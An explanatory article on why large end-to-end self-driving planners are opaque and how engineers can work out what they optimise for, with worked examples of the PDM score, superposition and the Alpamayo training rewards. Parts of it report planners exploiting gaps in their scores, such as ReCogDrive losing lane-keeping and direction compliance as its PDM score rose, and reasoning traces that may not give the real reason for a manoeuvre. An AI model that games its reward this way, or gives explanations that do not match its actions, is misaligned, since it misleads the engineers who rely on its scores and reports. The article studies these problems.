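# Large motion-planning networks: why they are opaque and how to find out what they optimise for

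## What a large planning network is, and what "optimise for" can mean

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. Its output is a trajectory, a series of future positions with a time attached to each. Engineers used to write much of the planner by hand, so anyone who wanted to know why a car had braked could look for the rule that made it brake. Some cars now get their trajectory from a single neural network with billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Engineers don't choose these numbers individually, and nobody can tell what the network is aiming for by looking at them. Two such networks may drive alike on familiar roads but differently on an unfamiliar one, because training gave them different aims or different habits. Finding out what such a network optimises for is therefore a research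 problem, and part of the difficulty is that "optimise for" has several meanings.

### From a chain of modules to one network

The older design is a chain of modules. A perception module finds the objects in the camera images and draws a box round each, a prediction module estimates where each object will go, and a planning module, often a large set of hand-written rules, picks a path among them. In *End-to-end Autonomous Driving*, a survey of more than 270 papers, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) say this design is easy to interpret and debug, because an engineer can print what each module passed to the next and find the one that went wrong. They object that the modules have separate targets. Engineers tune a detector for average precision, roughly how many objects it finds correctly, but they want the planner to drive safely and comfortably. A detector can lose the same score for missing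 a parked van as for missing a child in the road. Errors also accumulate down the chain, and hand-written rules cover only some of the situations that occur on the road.

An end-to-end model replaces the chain with one network that runs from sensor data to a trajectory, and training adjusts all of it together. The network has to be differentiable, meaning that we can use calculus to find whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter would reduce the error of the final plan. The idea dates back to at least 1988, when a small network called ALVINN took input from a camera and a laser range finder and produced a steering command.

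Chen and colleagues point out that an end-to-end model need not be completely opaque, since several of the best ones still produce object boxes and forecasts as intermediate outputs. However, the stages pass long lists of numbers to each other, and the boxes are partly a by-product, so a correct box on the engineer's screen no longer proves that the plan depended on it.

Engineers train these networks in two main ways. In imitation learning, they record people driving and adjust the network until its output resembles the recording. In reinforcement learning, the network drives, nearly always in a simulator, and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. When Chen and colleagues wrote their survey, no end-to-end driving network trained by reinforcement learning alone had matched those trained by imitation. Developers now often use imitation learning first and then reinforcement learning.

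Imitation in particular can lead a network to rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the reason the answer is right. For example, a car that is already slowing usually keeps slowing, so a network can predict much of a driver's braking without any information about why the driver was braking. The survey calls this failure causal confusion.

### From a camera frame to a trajectory

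Many recent end-to-end models are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are built on a language model and usually output text as well as a trajectory. NVIDIA publishes the weights of its Alpamayo VLAs, so it is possible to follow a camera frame through one of them. The details here are for the version that NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026) describes.

A front camera takes a picture of 1080 by 1920 pixels. Software shrinks it to 320 by 576, which leaves about one eleventh as many pixels. The network receives four frames from each of four cameras, a tenth of a second apart, for sixteen images in all. It also receives the ego status, which is the car's speed, acceleration and recent path. Alpamayo gets this as the car's last sixteen positions and orientations, from which speed and acceleration can be calculated. A line of text can add a navigation instruction.

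All of this goes into the larger part of the model, a vision-language network of 8.2 billion parameters. It converts images, text and past motion into activations, the internal numbers that later computation uses. It also writes a reasoning trace, a short text that explains the manoeuvre the car is about to make, such as slowing because the vehicle in front is braking. A second network of 2.3 billion parameters, which NVIDIA calls the action expert, turns the activations into motion. It works by diffusion, starting from random numbers and refining them over several steps until they form a plausible plan.

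The plan first takes the form of accelerations and curvatures. A simple model of how a vehicle moves converts them into 64 positions at intervals of a tenth of a second, which cover the next 6.4 seconds. A separate controller then has to work out the steering and braking that will keep the car on those positions. (Some networks skip this last stage and produce the control commands directly; Chen and colleagues found no clear difference in performance between the two designs.)

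Two features of this layout matter for finding out what the model optimises for. First, the process starts from random numbers, so the same scene can yield different trajectories on different runs, and a single plan is one sample from a range. Second, the model outputs the text and the trajectory separately. The action expert can access the computation that produced the text, but the layout does not by itself ensure that the trajectory follows from the reason given in the text.

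### How large the networks are, and where they run

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, released in March 2026, has about ten billion parameters. Its successor, Alpamayo 2 Super, has 34 billion, with 32 billion in a reasoning network and 2 billion in an action network. It also has a wider view, from up to seven cameras all round the car. Anyone can download the weights and check these parameter counts.

For Tesla, which has far more cars on the road, the public has only its executives' statements. In April 2026 Elon Musk, the chief executive, announced that version 15 of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD) would use a model with roughly ten times the parameters of the one then in its cars, the news site Teslarati reported. That ratio is the closest thing to a first-hand figure. On the call about first-quarter results, in Tesla's *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Musk described version 15 as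 a complete overhaul of the software architecture but gave no parameter count. The absolute numbers come second-hand from the Chinese news agency 网通社, whose *特斯拉在美国市场推出FSD v15，马斯克称实景视图仅动用AI4芯片一个TRIP加速器一半算力* (2026) reports growth from about one billion parameters to about ten billion, consistent with Musk's ratio. It credits the figures to Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work.

The deployment is large, though most of it predates the big network. Tesla had 1.74 million active subscriptions to supervised FSD, which requires a person to watch the road, at the end of September 2026. Its robotaxis had covered nearly 3.2 million kilometres with no driver. Both figures come from 苏 (2026), *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a report for Tencent's technology channel. Version 15 began to reach early-access customers only in late November (Nedelea, *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft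 Auto*). The robotaxis had an early form of it by July, but Elluswamy told investors then that it contained about 40 per cent of the planned improvements (call translated in Sina Finance's *Full text*, 2026). A ten-billion-parameter network therefore did not necessarily drive the robotaxis' kilometres.

A car's onboard memory limits the size of the network it can run. NVIDIA's example code stores each parameter in two bytes, so the 34 billion parameters of Alpamayo 2 Super take up about 68 gigabytes, not counting the memory needed to process images. Musk said Tesla's current in-car computer, AI4, has 16 gigabytes of memory per chip. That is enough for ten billion parameters at one byte each, but at two bytes each they would need 20 gigabytes.

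The largest models therefore often work as teachers. In distillation, engineers run a large network offline on many driving scenes and train a smaller student network to reproduce its results. The student then runs on the computer in the car. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* lists distillation first among the uses of the 34-billion-parameter model, and says the student can match either the teacher's outputs alone or its internal activations as well. Tesla has used the same method for its older vehicles. Their computer, Hardware 3, has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor, and on the first-quarter call Tesla promised those owners a distilled version of FSD 14.

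Distillation, in which engineers train a student network to match a teacher network's outputs, complicates the question of what a planner optimises for. An inspector may have a published teacher to study while the vehicles the public rides in use an unpublished student. The student can agree with the teacher on nearly every training scene while computing its answers differently, so findings about the teacher are only a reason to look for the same thing in the student.

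### How engineers score a plan

An open-loop test compares planned trajectories with recorded driving, and the plan does not change what happens next. The usual score is average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance in metres between matching points of two trajectories:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖planned position at time t − recorded position at time t‖

The sum is over the T points of the trajectory. A plan that stays one metre to the left of the human driver's path has an ADE of one metre, whether the space between them is empty tarmac or contains a cyclist.

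In a closed-loop test, in a simulator or on a road, the planner's output moves the car and so affects what the planner receives next. NVIDIA uses a lane change to illustrate how this differs from open-loop replay. In the replay, the car in the next lane follows its recorded path regardless of the lane change, whereas in a closed loop with reactive traffic it can brake. Small errors can also accumulate in a closed loop. If a plan drifts twenty centimetres towards the kerb, the next camera image comes from the drifted position, and after several such steps the network may receive images unlike any in its training data.

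Alpamayo's results show how insensitive the open-loop error can be. On 1,434 difficult recorded clips, the 34-billion-parameter model had an error of 0.911 metres and the smaller Alpamayo 1.5 Nano had an error of 0.916, a difference of five millimetres. Both figures are lenient, because the model proposes six trajectories and only the one closest to the recording counts. In closed-loop simulation on 913 reconstructed scenes, the larger model scored 1.50 on NVIDIA's driving score and the smaller scored 1.37, but with margins of 0.13 and 0.10 the two ranges overlap. The gain was clearer on LingoQA, a test of answering questions about driving scenes, where the score rose from 74.2 to 79.2. These results are stronger evidence that the extra parameters improve descriptions of the road than that they improve driving. Scores from different test sets are also not comparable. NVIDIA reports an error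 of 1.11 metres for the ten-billion-parameter model on a different set of 937 clips.

Ego status makes a low ADE even harder to interpret. A car doing 20 metres per second on a clear motorway will be about 20 metres further along in one second, and a network that receives the car's speed could predict this without camera input.

### Three meanings of "optimise for"

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 kilometres an hour behind a lorry. A traffic light eighty metres ahead is red, the lorry's brake lights are on, and the car has been slowing for the last second. The planner produces a trajectory that brings the car to a gentle stop behind the lorry. What was the planner optimising for?

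One answer is the training objective, the loss or reward that engineers wrote down and used to adjust the network. If they trained it by imitation, the objective was for its plans to match what human drivers did as closely as possible. If they used reinforcement learning, it may have been a reward for making progress and avoiding collisions, which Chen and colleagues describe as the typical choice. Neither objective includes the traffic light. A simulated car that crossed on red through a gap in the traffic would lose nothing under this reward, and Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that rewards this simple can encourage risky driving. The training objective is also distinct from what the engineers intended, presumably a car that obeys the law, and may capture that intention badly.

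"Optimise for" can also describe the network's behaviour. Someone who watched a thousand approaches to red lights might conclude that the car aims never to enter a junction on red, and might predict the next approach correctly. This goal summarises what the car does, and it can be accurate and useful even if nothing in the network corresponds to it.

People who build these systems often talk this way. On Tesla's first-quarter call, Musk said robotaxis had become "paranoid" and were sometimes "scared to move", for example at railway crossings. He also described cars that repeatedly tried to turn into a road closed for construction, going round the block after each attempt. This behaviour could come from a planner stubbornly pursuing a goal, or equally from a navigation system that gave the same instruction on every lap to a planner with no record of the previous one.

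The third answer is the learned objective, which is the goal, if any, that the trained network's own computation pursues. Training keeps parameters that score well, but many different computations score about equally well on the recorded scenes. In the scene with the lorry, at least three would produce the same gentle stop. The network might respond to the lorry's braking, or to the red light, or it might only extend the deceleration already present in its ego status. The three computations produce different plans when somebody changes only one relevant element of the scene.

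| What the plan depends on | Original scene | Lorry removed, light red | Lorry braking, light green | Ego status altered to show steady speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lorry's braking | slows | keeps speed | slows | slows |
| The red light | slows | slows | keeps speed | slows |
| The car's own recent deceleration | slows | slows | slows | keeps speed |

In the original scene, all three have the same ADE, and an observer would attribute the same goal to them. Only one of them stops at a red light on an empty road for the right reason. Even a complete table of this kind would identify a dependence but not yet a goal, since a network that brakes whenever a lorry brakes may be running a reflex. Establishing whether a planner has an objective at all requires separate evidence. The table has only three rows because the scene is simple and somebody thought of three candidates. Nobody has a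 complete list of candidates for a network of ten billion parameters on a real street.

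## Why these networks resist inspection

Engineers could once test what a planner depended on by editing the list of objects it received. To find out whether a car was slowing for a lorry, they deleted the lorry from the list, ran the planner again and compared the two plans.

An end-to-end model has no such list. To remove the lorry from Alpamayo's input, somebody has to paint it out of up to sixteen camera images, along with its shadow and its reflection in wet tarmac. A clumsy edit may change the plan, so the result can be hard to interpret.

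Tesla's software went through this change in stages. According to *四大工程秘密*, a Chinese trade analysis from 钛媒体, the older system first worked out which cells of a three-dimensional grid were occupied, then detected lanes, vehicles and pedestrians separately and passed the results to a planning module. Tesla began to phase out these hand-specified outputs with version 12 of FSD. In version 15, a vision encoder turns camera video into a sequence of feature vectors 18 times a second. An engineer can record every number in these vectors, but no number has an assigned meaning such as "distance to the lorry".

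Engineers gave up the old interfaces partly because information about uncertainty could be lost between modules. A detector that assigns a 60 per cent probability to a pedestrian must either put the pedestrian on the list or leave them off, unless the list can record that uncertainty and the planner can use it. *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, a 2019 paper by Zeng, Luo and colleagues from Uber and the University of Toronto, gives the difficulty of passing uncertainty between modules as one reason to train the whole system together.

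### More features than neurons

Without a list, one could look for a neuron that is active whenever there is a lorry ahead, but the network may not have one. A network can store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. Researchers call this superposition, and two neurons and three features are enough to show how it works.

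Suppose the network needs to represent a closed railway barrier, a horse on the road and a toll booth. It gives each one an arrow in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

barrier = (1, 0), horse = (−0.5, 0.87), toll booth = (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number is the activation of neuron A and the second is that of neuron B. If several features are present, the activations are the sum of their arrows. To recover a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in that feature's arrow, adds the two products and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative.

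| Scene | Neuron A | Neuron B | Barrier recovered | Horse recovered | Toll booth recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Horse only | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Toll booth only | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Barrier and horse | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scheme works perfectly when only one of the three is present. When two are present, the network recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, the arrows cancel and no trace of any of them remains. Horses, toll booths and railway barriers almost never appear together, so a network trained on ordinary roads would lose very little by storing them this way.

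Inspecting one neuron at a time gives a confusing picture. Neuron A responds to a horse, a toll booth and a barrier, and its value is the same for the horse as for the toll booth. Switching the neuron off doesn't isolate its role either, because this completely erases the network's representation of the barrier and weakens those of the other two by a quarter.

Real layers have thousands of neurons. In a layer of 4,096, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/64, compared with a half in the example, so the layer can hold many more features than neurons with little interference. The inspector then has to find each feature's direction without a list of the features. Researchers try to do this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary.

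### From a path back to its causes

When a network classifies a photograph as a stop sign, its output is a single score, and we can calculate which pixels raised it. A planner outputs a path and a speed for every point on it, and the two may depend on different parts of the scene. For example, a plan might slow the car slightly because of a lorry's brake lights and move it thirty centimetres to the left because of a cyclist. We can't explain why the planner chose this path until we pick a quantity to explain, such as the speed after three seconds or the smallest gap to the cyclist, and each quantity may depend on a different part of the image.

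A single plan is also only a small part of a manoeuvre. A planner that updates ten times a second makes a hundred plans in ten seconds, and each plan affects the images used to make the next. The last plan before a collision may be the best available from a position the car should never have been in, and the error may be in a lane change several seconds earlier. An inspector cannot simply alter an early frame of the recording and replay the rest, because the later frames show the road from where the car actually went.

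Ego status makes this worse. Once the car has begun to slow, a planner that responds to the lorry and one that merely continues braking can again produce the same plans. Their plans differ only at the start of braking, which may last a few frames.

### Which network, and who has it

The network in many cars is a distilled student, which may rely on fewer cues than its teacher. Suppose that in the training scenes the lorry ahead always brakes when the light is red. A large teacher may respond to both the light and the lorry. A much smaller student can match the teacher's plans on all these scenes by responding only to the lorry, which is larger in the image and easier to detect. Engineers would find the difference only by running the student on scenes where just one of the cues is present.

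Outsiders often cannot run such a test because they lack the network's weights. Without them, they can observe what the car does but cannot measure or alter the network's activations. Published weights like Alpamayo's are unusual for a large planner, and 钛媒体 notes that Tesla has not even disclosed the size or internal structure of its version 15 encoder.

The training data matters almost as much, because a network learns shortcuts from patterns in that data. To establish that brake lights and red lights always coincided, somebody has to check how many scenes contain one without the other. Tesla says it trained the encoder on millions of internet videos, which gives outsiders a sense of the scale but doesn't let them count those scenes.

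### A planner with a visible cost

Some designers have tried to build planners that engineers can read directly. Zeng and colleagues designed a network that assigns a cost to every place the car could be at every moment in the next few seconds. Its input is a detailed map and ten sweeps of a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. A shared backbone processes both and feeds two branches. One branch draws boxes round other vehicles and forecasts their motion, and the other produces the costs.

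To choose a plan, the software samples many trajectories that a car could physically follow. Half are straight lines, a quarter are arcs of circles and a quarter are curves that tighten steadily, as when a driver turns the wheel at a constant rate. Each also gets a constant acceleration of between −5 and 5 metres per second squared. The software then adds up the costs along each trajectory and picks the lowest total:

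chosen trajectory = the s that minimises Σ cₜ(sₜ)

Here sₜ is the car's position at time t and cₜ is the cost map for that time. The planner uses a sample of feasible trajectories because finding the exact minimum over all of them would take too long.

Suppose a parked van partly blocks the lane. Driving straight on has costs of 2, 3 and 40 over three time steps, a total of 45, while steering round the van has costs of 2, 10 and 12, a total of 24, so the car steers round it. An engineer can see that the car did this because of the 40, and can work out that lowering it to 10 would have sent the car straight on, at a total of 15. This is an advantage over most displays of a network's internals, because the system is built so that the plan depends on these numbers.

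The costs are less informative about why the network produced the 40. The researchers had no correct costs to train on, so they trained the network to give the human driver's trajectory a lower cost than other trajectories, by a margin. A place can therefore have a high cost because there is a van in it or because human drivers in similar scenes rarely went there. The map looks the same in both cases, so a high cost does not necessarily indicate danger.

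The size of a cost is also partly arbitrary. Every trajectory passes through exactly one position at each time step, so adding 100 to the cost of every position at one step raises all the totals by 100 and does not change which trajectory is chosen. The researchers limit costs to between −1,000 and 1,000, partly to stop this drift. Because each cost belongs to a place and a time, the sum cannot penalise hard braking directly. The range of sampled accelerations limits how hard the car can brake, and the cost map does not show that limit.

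The boxes are weaker evidence than the costs. Both branches start from the backbone's activations, so the cost branch does not receive the boxes as input. Training the backbone on detection as well as planning probably gives the cost branch access to information about nearby vehicles, but it does not guarantee that the branch uses it. The network could draw a perfect box round a van and still assign a low cost to driving through it.

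### Extra outputs

The same reasoning applies to any auxiliary output, which engineers add alongside the plan for training or inspection. The plan and the boxes are different functions, g(z) and h(z), of the shared activations z. A correct box shows that z contains enough information to locate the van. Finding out whether g uses that information requires changing z or the scene and checking how the plan responds. A missing box does not show that the plan is unaffected by the van, because g may depend on activations that h does not use.

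UniAD, a network from 2023, has more of these outputs than the Uber planner. It tracks objects, maps the lanes, forecasts how others will move and predicts which areas will be occupied before it plans a path. These stages run in sequence, so the plan is more closely tied to the intermediate results than it would be with parallel branches. But the stages mostly pass on vectors of activations, so erasing a finished box from the screen would not change the path. The occupancy prediction is an exception, because UniAD adjusts its final path to avoid the areas it predicts will be occupied. An engineer can edit that prediction to test how much it affects the plan.

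A planner can also have a separate head, a small output network, for each driving score. Hydra-MDP, an NVIDIA design from 2024, predicts several scores for each trajectory in a fixed set, including scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. Software then combines the scores using weights chosen by engineers. If the car passes too close to a cyclist, an engineer can check whether the collision head underestimated the risk or a high progress score outweighed it. The engineer would retrain the network in the first case and change the weights in the second.

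Of these designs, this one comes closest to a written statement of what the planner optimises for. However, each score is itself a network's prediction and may rest on a shortcut. The scores also omit anything that has no head, so if no head covers traffic lights, the scores cannot explain why the car stopped at one. Hydra-MDP also has a head that scores resemblance to human driving, and that single score can combine every habit the other heads leave out.

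Tesla also uses auxiliary outputs, including plain-language answers about why the model made a decision. According to a summary by Sawyer Merritt, who posts about the company, Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said in a talk that these predictions help engineers with debugging but do not drive the car. Plain-language answers and a VLA's reasoning trace therefore need the same checking as a bounding box.

### Reality View

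Version 15 of FSD gave drivers a much more elaborate auxiliary output called Reality View, which fills the car's screen with a moving picture of the surrounding street, as if a camera were following the car from above. Tesla's earlier display took boxes, object types and lane lines from the driving software and drew them in a game engine with ready-made 3D models. Not Tesla App's *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean*, an enthusiast guide to the older software, warned that even these drawings did not correspond one-to-one to what the car could detect and use in decisions, although Tesla kept the two close.

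*不靠遊戲引擎 特斯拉車機即時生成路況* (陳, 2026) reports Elon Musk's posts on X about how Tesla generates its new on-screen picture. The shared vision encoder sends its features to a driving model of about three billion parameters, which outputs steering and acceleration, and to a separate diffusion model of about one billion parameters, which draws the screen. The diffusion model adds noise to its previous picture, then removes the noise using the newest features as a guide. Each pass produces eight images for playback at 36 a second.

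The three billion parameters do not match the roughly ten billion that 网通社 reported for version 15. The encoder might account for the difference, or the early release might not contain the full planned network, but Tesla has not published enough to determine the reason.

Elluswamy's description also differs from Musk's. 新智元's *马斯克把GTA 6搬上特斯拉！FSD端到端实时生世界，一脚油开进3A游戏* (2026) reports Elluswamy as saying that the end-to-end model that drives the car also draws the world outside. The two accounts are compatible if he was counting the encoder and both branches as one model. In Musk's account, which is more detailed, the driving branch and the picture branch share only the encoder.

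Both 陳 and 钛媒体 claim more than this supports. 陳 treats the picture as the result of the driving system's understanding of its surroundings, and 钛媒体 says that the puddles, potholes and obstacles on the screen are the ones the driving model has recognised. But the diffusion model draws the picture, and it may have taken a puddle from the current features, carried it over from the previous picture, or filled a gap with one because streets often have them. Even if the features contain the puddle, they pass through three billion parameters of the driving model before reaching the steering.

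Early drives gave examples of the gap. 新智元 reported that one owner was amazed to see ocean waves on the screen, though the driving model has no obvious use for waves. 钛媒体 reported that the lettering on road signs wobbled and changed shape as cars passed. This confirms that a network is generating the picture, but it is not evidence that the driving model misreads signs, because the fault may lie entirely in the picture branch. In another case, the screen showed a large fallen tree branch across the road at night, and the car backed up and drove round it. The picture and the driving agreed, as they would if each branch of the network had used the shared features to detect the obstacle separately.

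The picture on the screen also lags behind the road, as Musk acknowledged. The car spreads each pass over four cycles of the encoder, or about 222 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about three metres. The driving model may already be responding to newer features. Anyone using a screen recording to investigate a crash would have to correct for the delay, but Tesla has not said how long it is in total.

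The most useful parts of the display for a driver are probably the least realistic ones: a floating arrow that shows which exit FSD plans to take at a roundabout, and pins that mark parking spaces. They show the plan itself, so a driver can compare them with what the car does next and intervene early if the arrow points the wrong way. They do not show the reason for the plan. Their link to the planner also seems to vary. 新智元 reports that tapping another pin makes the car change its destination at once, but on the test drive Nedelea describes, tapping another space did nothing until the driver switched to manual control, selected the space and re-engaged FSD.

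Owners could learn more when the car's driving doesn't match the picture on the screen. If the car brakes for a pedestrian who never appears on the screen, the driving model probably had information that wasn't in the picture. If it drives through a pothole that the screen showed early enough to avoid, the encoder may have captured the pothole without the driving model responding to it. Tesla's engineers can test this more directly by altering the encoder's features for one object and checking whether the picture changes, the path changes, or both.

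## Recording what training rewarded

Engineers can learn a lot about a planner before altering any of its features, because they wrote the code that trained it. The training objective is a formula that anyone with the code can copy out. A large planner usually has several objectives, which adjust different parts of the network at different stages, and the choice of training scenes changes what each one rewards. Recording all this is mostly clerical work, but it narrows down what the network could have learned to optimise for.

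### Matching a recorded path

The plainest imitation objective uses the displacement error itself as the loss. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), which describes an early model in the Alpamayo family, uses two less direct versions. Engineers round each acceleration and curvature in the recorded path to one of a fixed set of values, which turns 64 time steps into 128 tokens. The language model then learns to predict the reasoning trace followed by these tokens:

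loss = −log P(reasoning trace, path tokens | camera images, past motion)

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the text in the dataset and to the driver's actual controls. The action expert, which produces the path the car follows, has its own loss. Engineers blend the recorded controls a with random noise ε and train the expert to output the direction from the noise to the recording:

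blend = t·a + (1 − t)·ε

loss = ‖expert's output − (a − ε)‖

Here t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the recording). The engineers stop this second loss from adjusting the language model, even though the expert produces its path from the language model's activations.

Neither formula includes a reason for driving one way or another. They also give the network little practice at recovering from its own errors. A driver who is ten centimetres off centre on a straight motorway will usually carry straight on for the next few seconds, and a perfect imitator would do the same.

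### Many proposals and a scorer

A recording contains one path, even where several were reasonable. If half the drivers pass a traffic island on the left and half on the right, the single plan with the lowest squared error runs into the island. Many planners therefore generate several paths and select one.

Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, built a small planner of this kind with one front camera and 50 proposals per scene. They measured the displacement error e of each proposal and trained the network on the best five alone, a winner-take-all loss:

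path loss = (1/5) × Σ e, over the five proposals closest to the recording

The other 45 paths receive no correction in that scene. The loss is the same whether one of them is a sensible alternative or goes through a hedge. Finding an alarming path among the proposals therefore doesn't show that training rewarded it.

A second small network, the scorer, has to pick one. The researchers trained it to predict each proposal's error, and the planner outputs the path with the lowest prediction:

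scorer loss = (1/50) × Σ (predicted error − actual error)²

The planner is trained so that this loss does not change the proposals. It thus has two training objectives, to produce a few paths near the human's and to estimate how far each path is from the human's, and neither explicitly includes safety.

A scorer can also learn to predict a driving score. *iPad* (2025) trains its scorer with binary cross-entropy against a score S between 0 and 1:

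scorer loss = −S·log(prediction) − (1 − S)·log(1 − prediction)

For a single known outcome, this is lowest when the prediction equals S. When scenes that look alike end differently, the best prediction is their average score. What the score rewards then determines what the planner was trained to choose.

### The PDM score

The target in iPad is the PDM score from *NAVSIM* (2024), a widely used benchmark. Its software takes a four-second plan and drives a simulated car along it on a simplified overhead map, while other road users follow their recorded paths. It then calculates:

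PDM score = collision × road × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·comfort) / 12

| Term | Value |
|---|---|
| Collision | 1 with no at-fault collision, 0.5 after hitting a static object, 0 after hitting a road user |
| Road | 1 if the car stays on the drivable area, otherwise 0 |
| Progress | Distance along the route, as a fraction of what a rule-based planner estimates it could safely cover |
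| Time to collision | 0 if at any step the car, continuing at the same speed and heading, would soon hit another vehicle, otherwise 1 |
| Comfort | 1 if acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits, otherwise 0 |

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, use an extended version for the benchmark's second edition:

extended score = collision × road × direction × traffic lights × (5·progress + 5·time to collision + 2·lane keeping + 2·history comfort + 2·extended comfort) / 16

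The score is now also multiplied by terms for driving direction and traffic lights, so running a red light brings the whole score to zero. History comfort takes the car's recent motion into account, and extended comfort compares consecutive plans. If the human driver broke a rule in the same scene, the planner isn't penalised for breaking it. The researchers added this exemption for cases such as briefly entering the oncoming lane to pass an obstacle, but a network trained on the score is exempt whatever its reason for crossing the line.

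### What progress is worth in collision risk

The weights set how much progress offsets a given amount of danger. Suppose a parked van hides part of a pavement, and a pedestrian may step out from behind it. On a cautious path, the car slows down and makes 0.6 of the possible progress, while on a pushy path it keeps its speed and makes 1.0.

cautious path = (5 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 0.83

pushy path = (5 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 2 × 1) / 12 = 1.0 if nobody steps out, and 0 if the car hits the pedestrian

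If the pushy path has a collision probability of p, its expected score is 1 − p, which beats the cautious path until p passes about 17 per cent, or one collision in six. If the full distance is 40 metres, the car accepts up to that risk to gain 16 metres. In general, the break-even risk is 5 × (1 − cautious progress) / 12, so each extra tenth of the distance that the pushy path gains raises the break-even risk by about four percentage points.

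This assumes that the cautious path carries no risk, that any collision is the car's fault, and that the pushy path gets full marks for everything else when it doesn't hit anyone. The last assumption favours the pushy path, because a near miss that fails the time-to-collision test would reduce its score to 0.58, below that of the cautious path. If a near miss is as likely as a collision, the break-even risk falls to about 12 per cent.

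The calculation also assumes that the planner chooses the plan with the highest expected score. In NAVSIM, the recorded traffic fixes each plan's score, but the scorer has to predict it from images taken beforehand. The scorer does best in training by predicting the plan's average score over similar scenes. If it does so, the plan with the highest predicted score is also the one with the highest expected score.

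Developers change these weights. According to Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Score Becomes the Target*, the planner Qwen-Drive learned from a reward with weights of 6, 4 and 2, plus a term for staying near the recorded path. Leaving that extra term out, the same two paths give the following results:

| Scoring rule | Cautious path | Break-even collision risk |
|---|---|---|
| PDM score, pedestrian | 0.83 | 17% |
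| PDM score, static object | 0.83 | 33% |
| Extended score, pedestrian | 0.88 | 12.5% |
| Weights of 6, 4 and 2, pedestrian | 0.80 | 20% |

Human drivers do not maximise this score. In NAVSIM's test scenes they averaged 0.948 overall, with 0.875 on progress and almost full marks on everything else, so progress accounts for nearly all of the missing 0.052. A planner can gain those points by driving further than the people did, and would still score higher than them with a collision risk of up to 5 per cent.

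*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) shows how much the progress term matters when a scorer is trained on rewards alone, without human paths. With only the safety terms, the planner avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6 per cent of scenes but made only 63.3 per cent of the possible progress, close to the cautious path in the example. Adding the progress reward raised the extended score from 72.0 to 82.4.

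### Gaps in the score

A record of the objective should also list what the objective does not penalise. The original PDM score ignores traffic lights and stop signs, does not treat a car hit from behind as at fault, and gives driving direction a weight of zero. To test the effect of that zero weight, Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of plans with the same speeds and shifted one plan in each pair sideways into an oncoming lane. The shifted plans covered an average of 8.8 metres against the traffic, and the mean score changed by 0.00002.

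Training can push a network into such gaps. Reinforcement learning on the PDM score raised the score of the smaller version of a planner called ReCogDrive from 0.863 to 0.905, but the planner's lane keeping fell from 0.860 to 0.802, its direction compliance also fell, and the jitter in its planned headings more than tripled. The jitter had little effect on the score because the simulated controller smooths the motion before the software scores it. Another planner, NoRD, trained on the same kind of reward but improved on nearly every measure, including direction compliance. It started from a much lower score, so it had more ways to improve. The score doesn't directly reward a behaviour with zero weight, but the behaviour may persist or improve for other reasons.

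The score used in training may also differ from the published one, so an inspector who copied the official formula could have the wrong objective. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) trains a separate output on driving direction even though the benchmark gives it no weight. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) fixes two flaws in a score based on human raters. The official version checks the car's position only at three and five seconds, so a path could wander in between. It also counts only the best match among up to three rated paths, so a model could overfit to whichever is easiest to match. The training version checks the position every second from one to five and averages over the rated paths, with weights that the planner cannot influence.

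### Rewards for text and motion

Reinforcement learning in *Alpamayo-R1* follows two stages of imitation. The model makes several attempts at the same scene, each with a reasoning trace and a path, and each attempt i gets a reward r. The algorithm, GRPO, compares the rewards within the group:

advantage Aᵢ = rᵢ − average reward of the group

weight of attempt i = exp(β·Aᵢ) / Σ exp(β·Aⱼ)

If three attempts earn rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and β = 1, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training raises the probability of each attempt in proportion to its weight, so the model shifts towards the one with the highest reward. Another term penalises moving far from the imitation-trained model, so imitation remains part of the objective.

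Training compares each attempt only with others in its group, so it doesn't correct a fault that every attempt shares. If they all cross on red, none gains an advantage for stopping.

The reward has three parts. A separate large model grades the reasoning trace from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the trace in the dataset. A rule then checks whether the manoeuvre in the text matches the path, for one point or none. A trace that gives the wrong reason for braking still earns this point if the car brakes. The third part concerns the path alone:

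path reward = λ₁·‖planned − recorded‖² + λ₂·(1 if the path collides, otherwise 0) + λ₃·jerk

The reward should fall as any of the three quantities rises, so the λs have to be negative. The record should include their sizes, because the ratio of λ₂ to λ₁ determines how far the car may depart from the human's path to avoid a collision.

The researchers added the rewards one at a time to a version with half a billion parameters:

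| Training | ADE | Text grade | Text matches path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + text reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + text and matching rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
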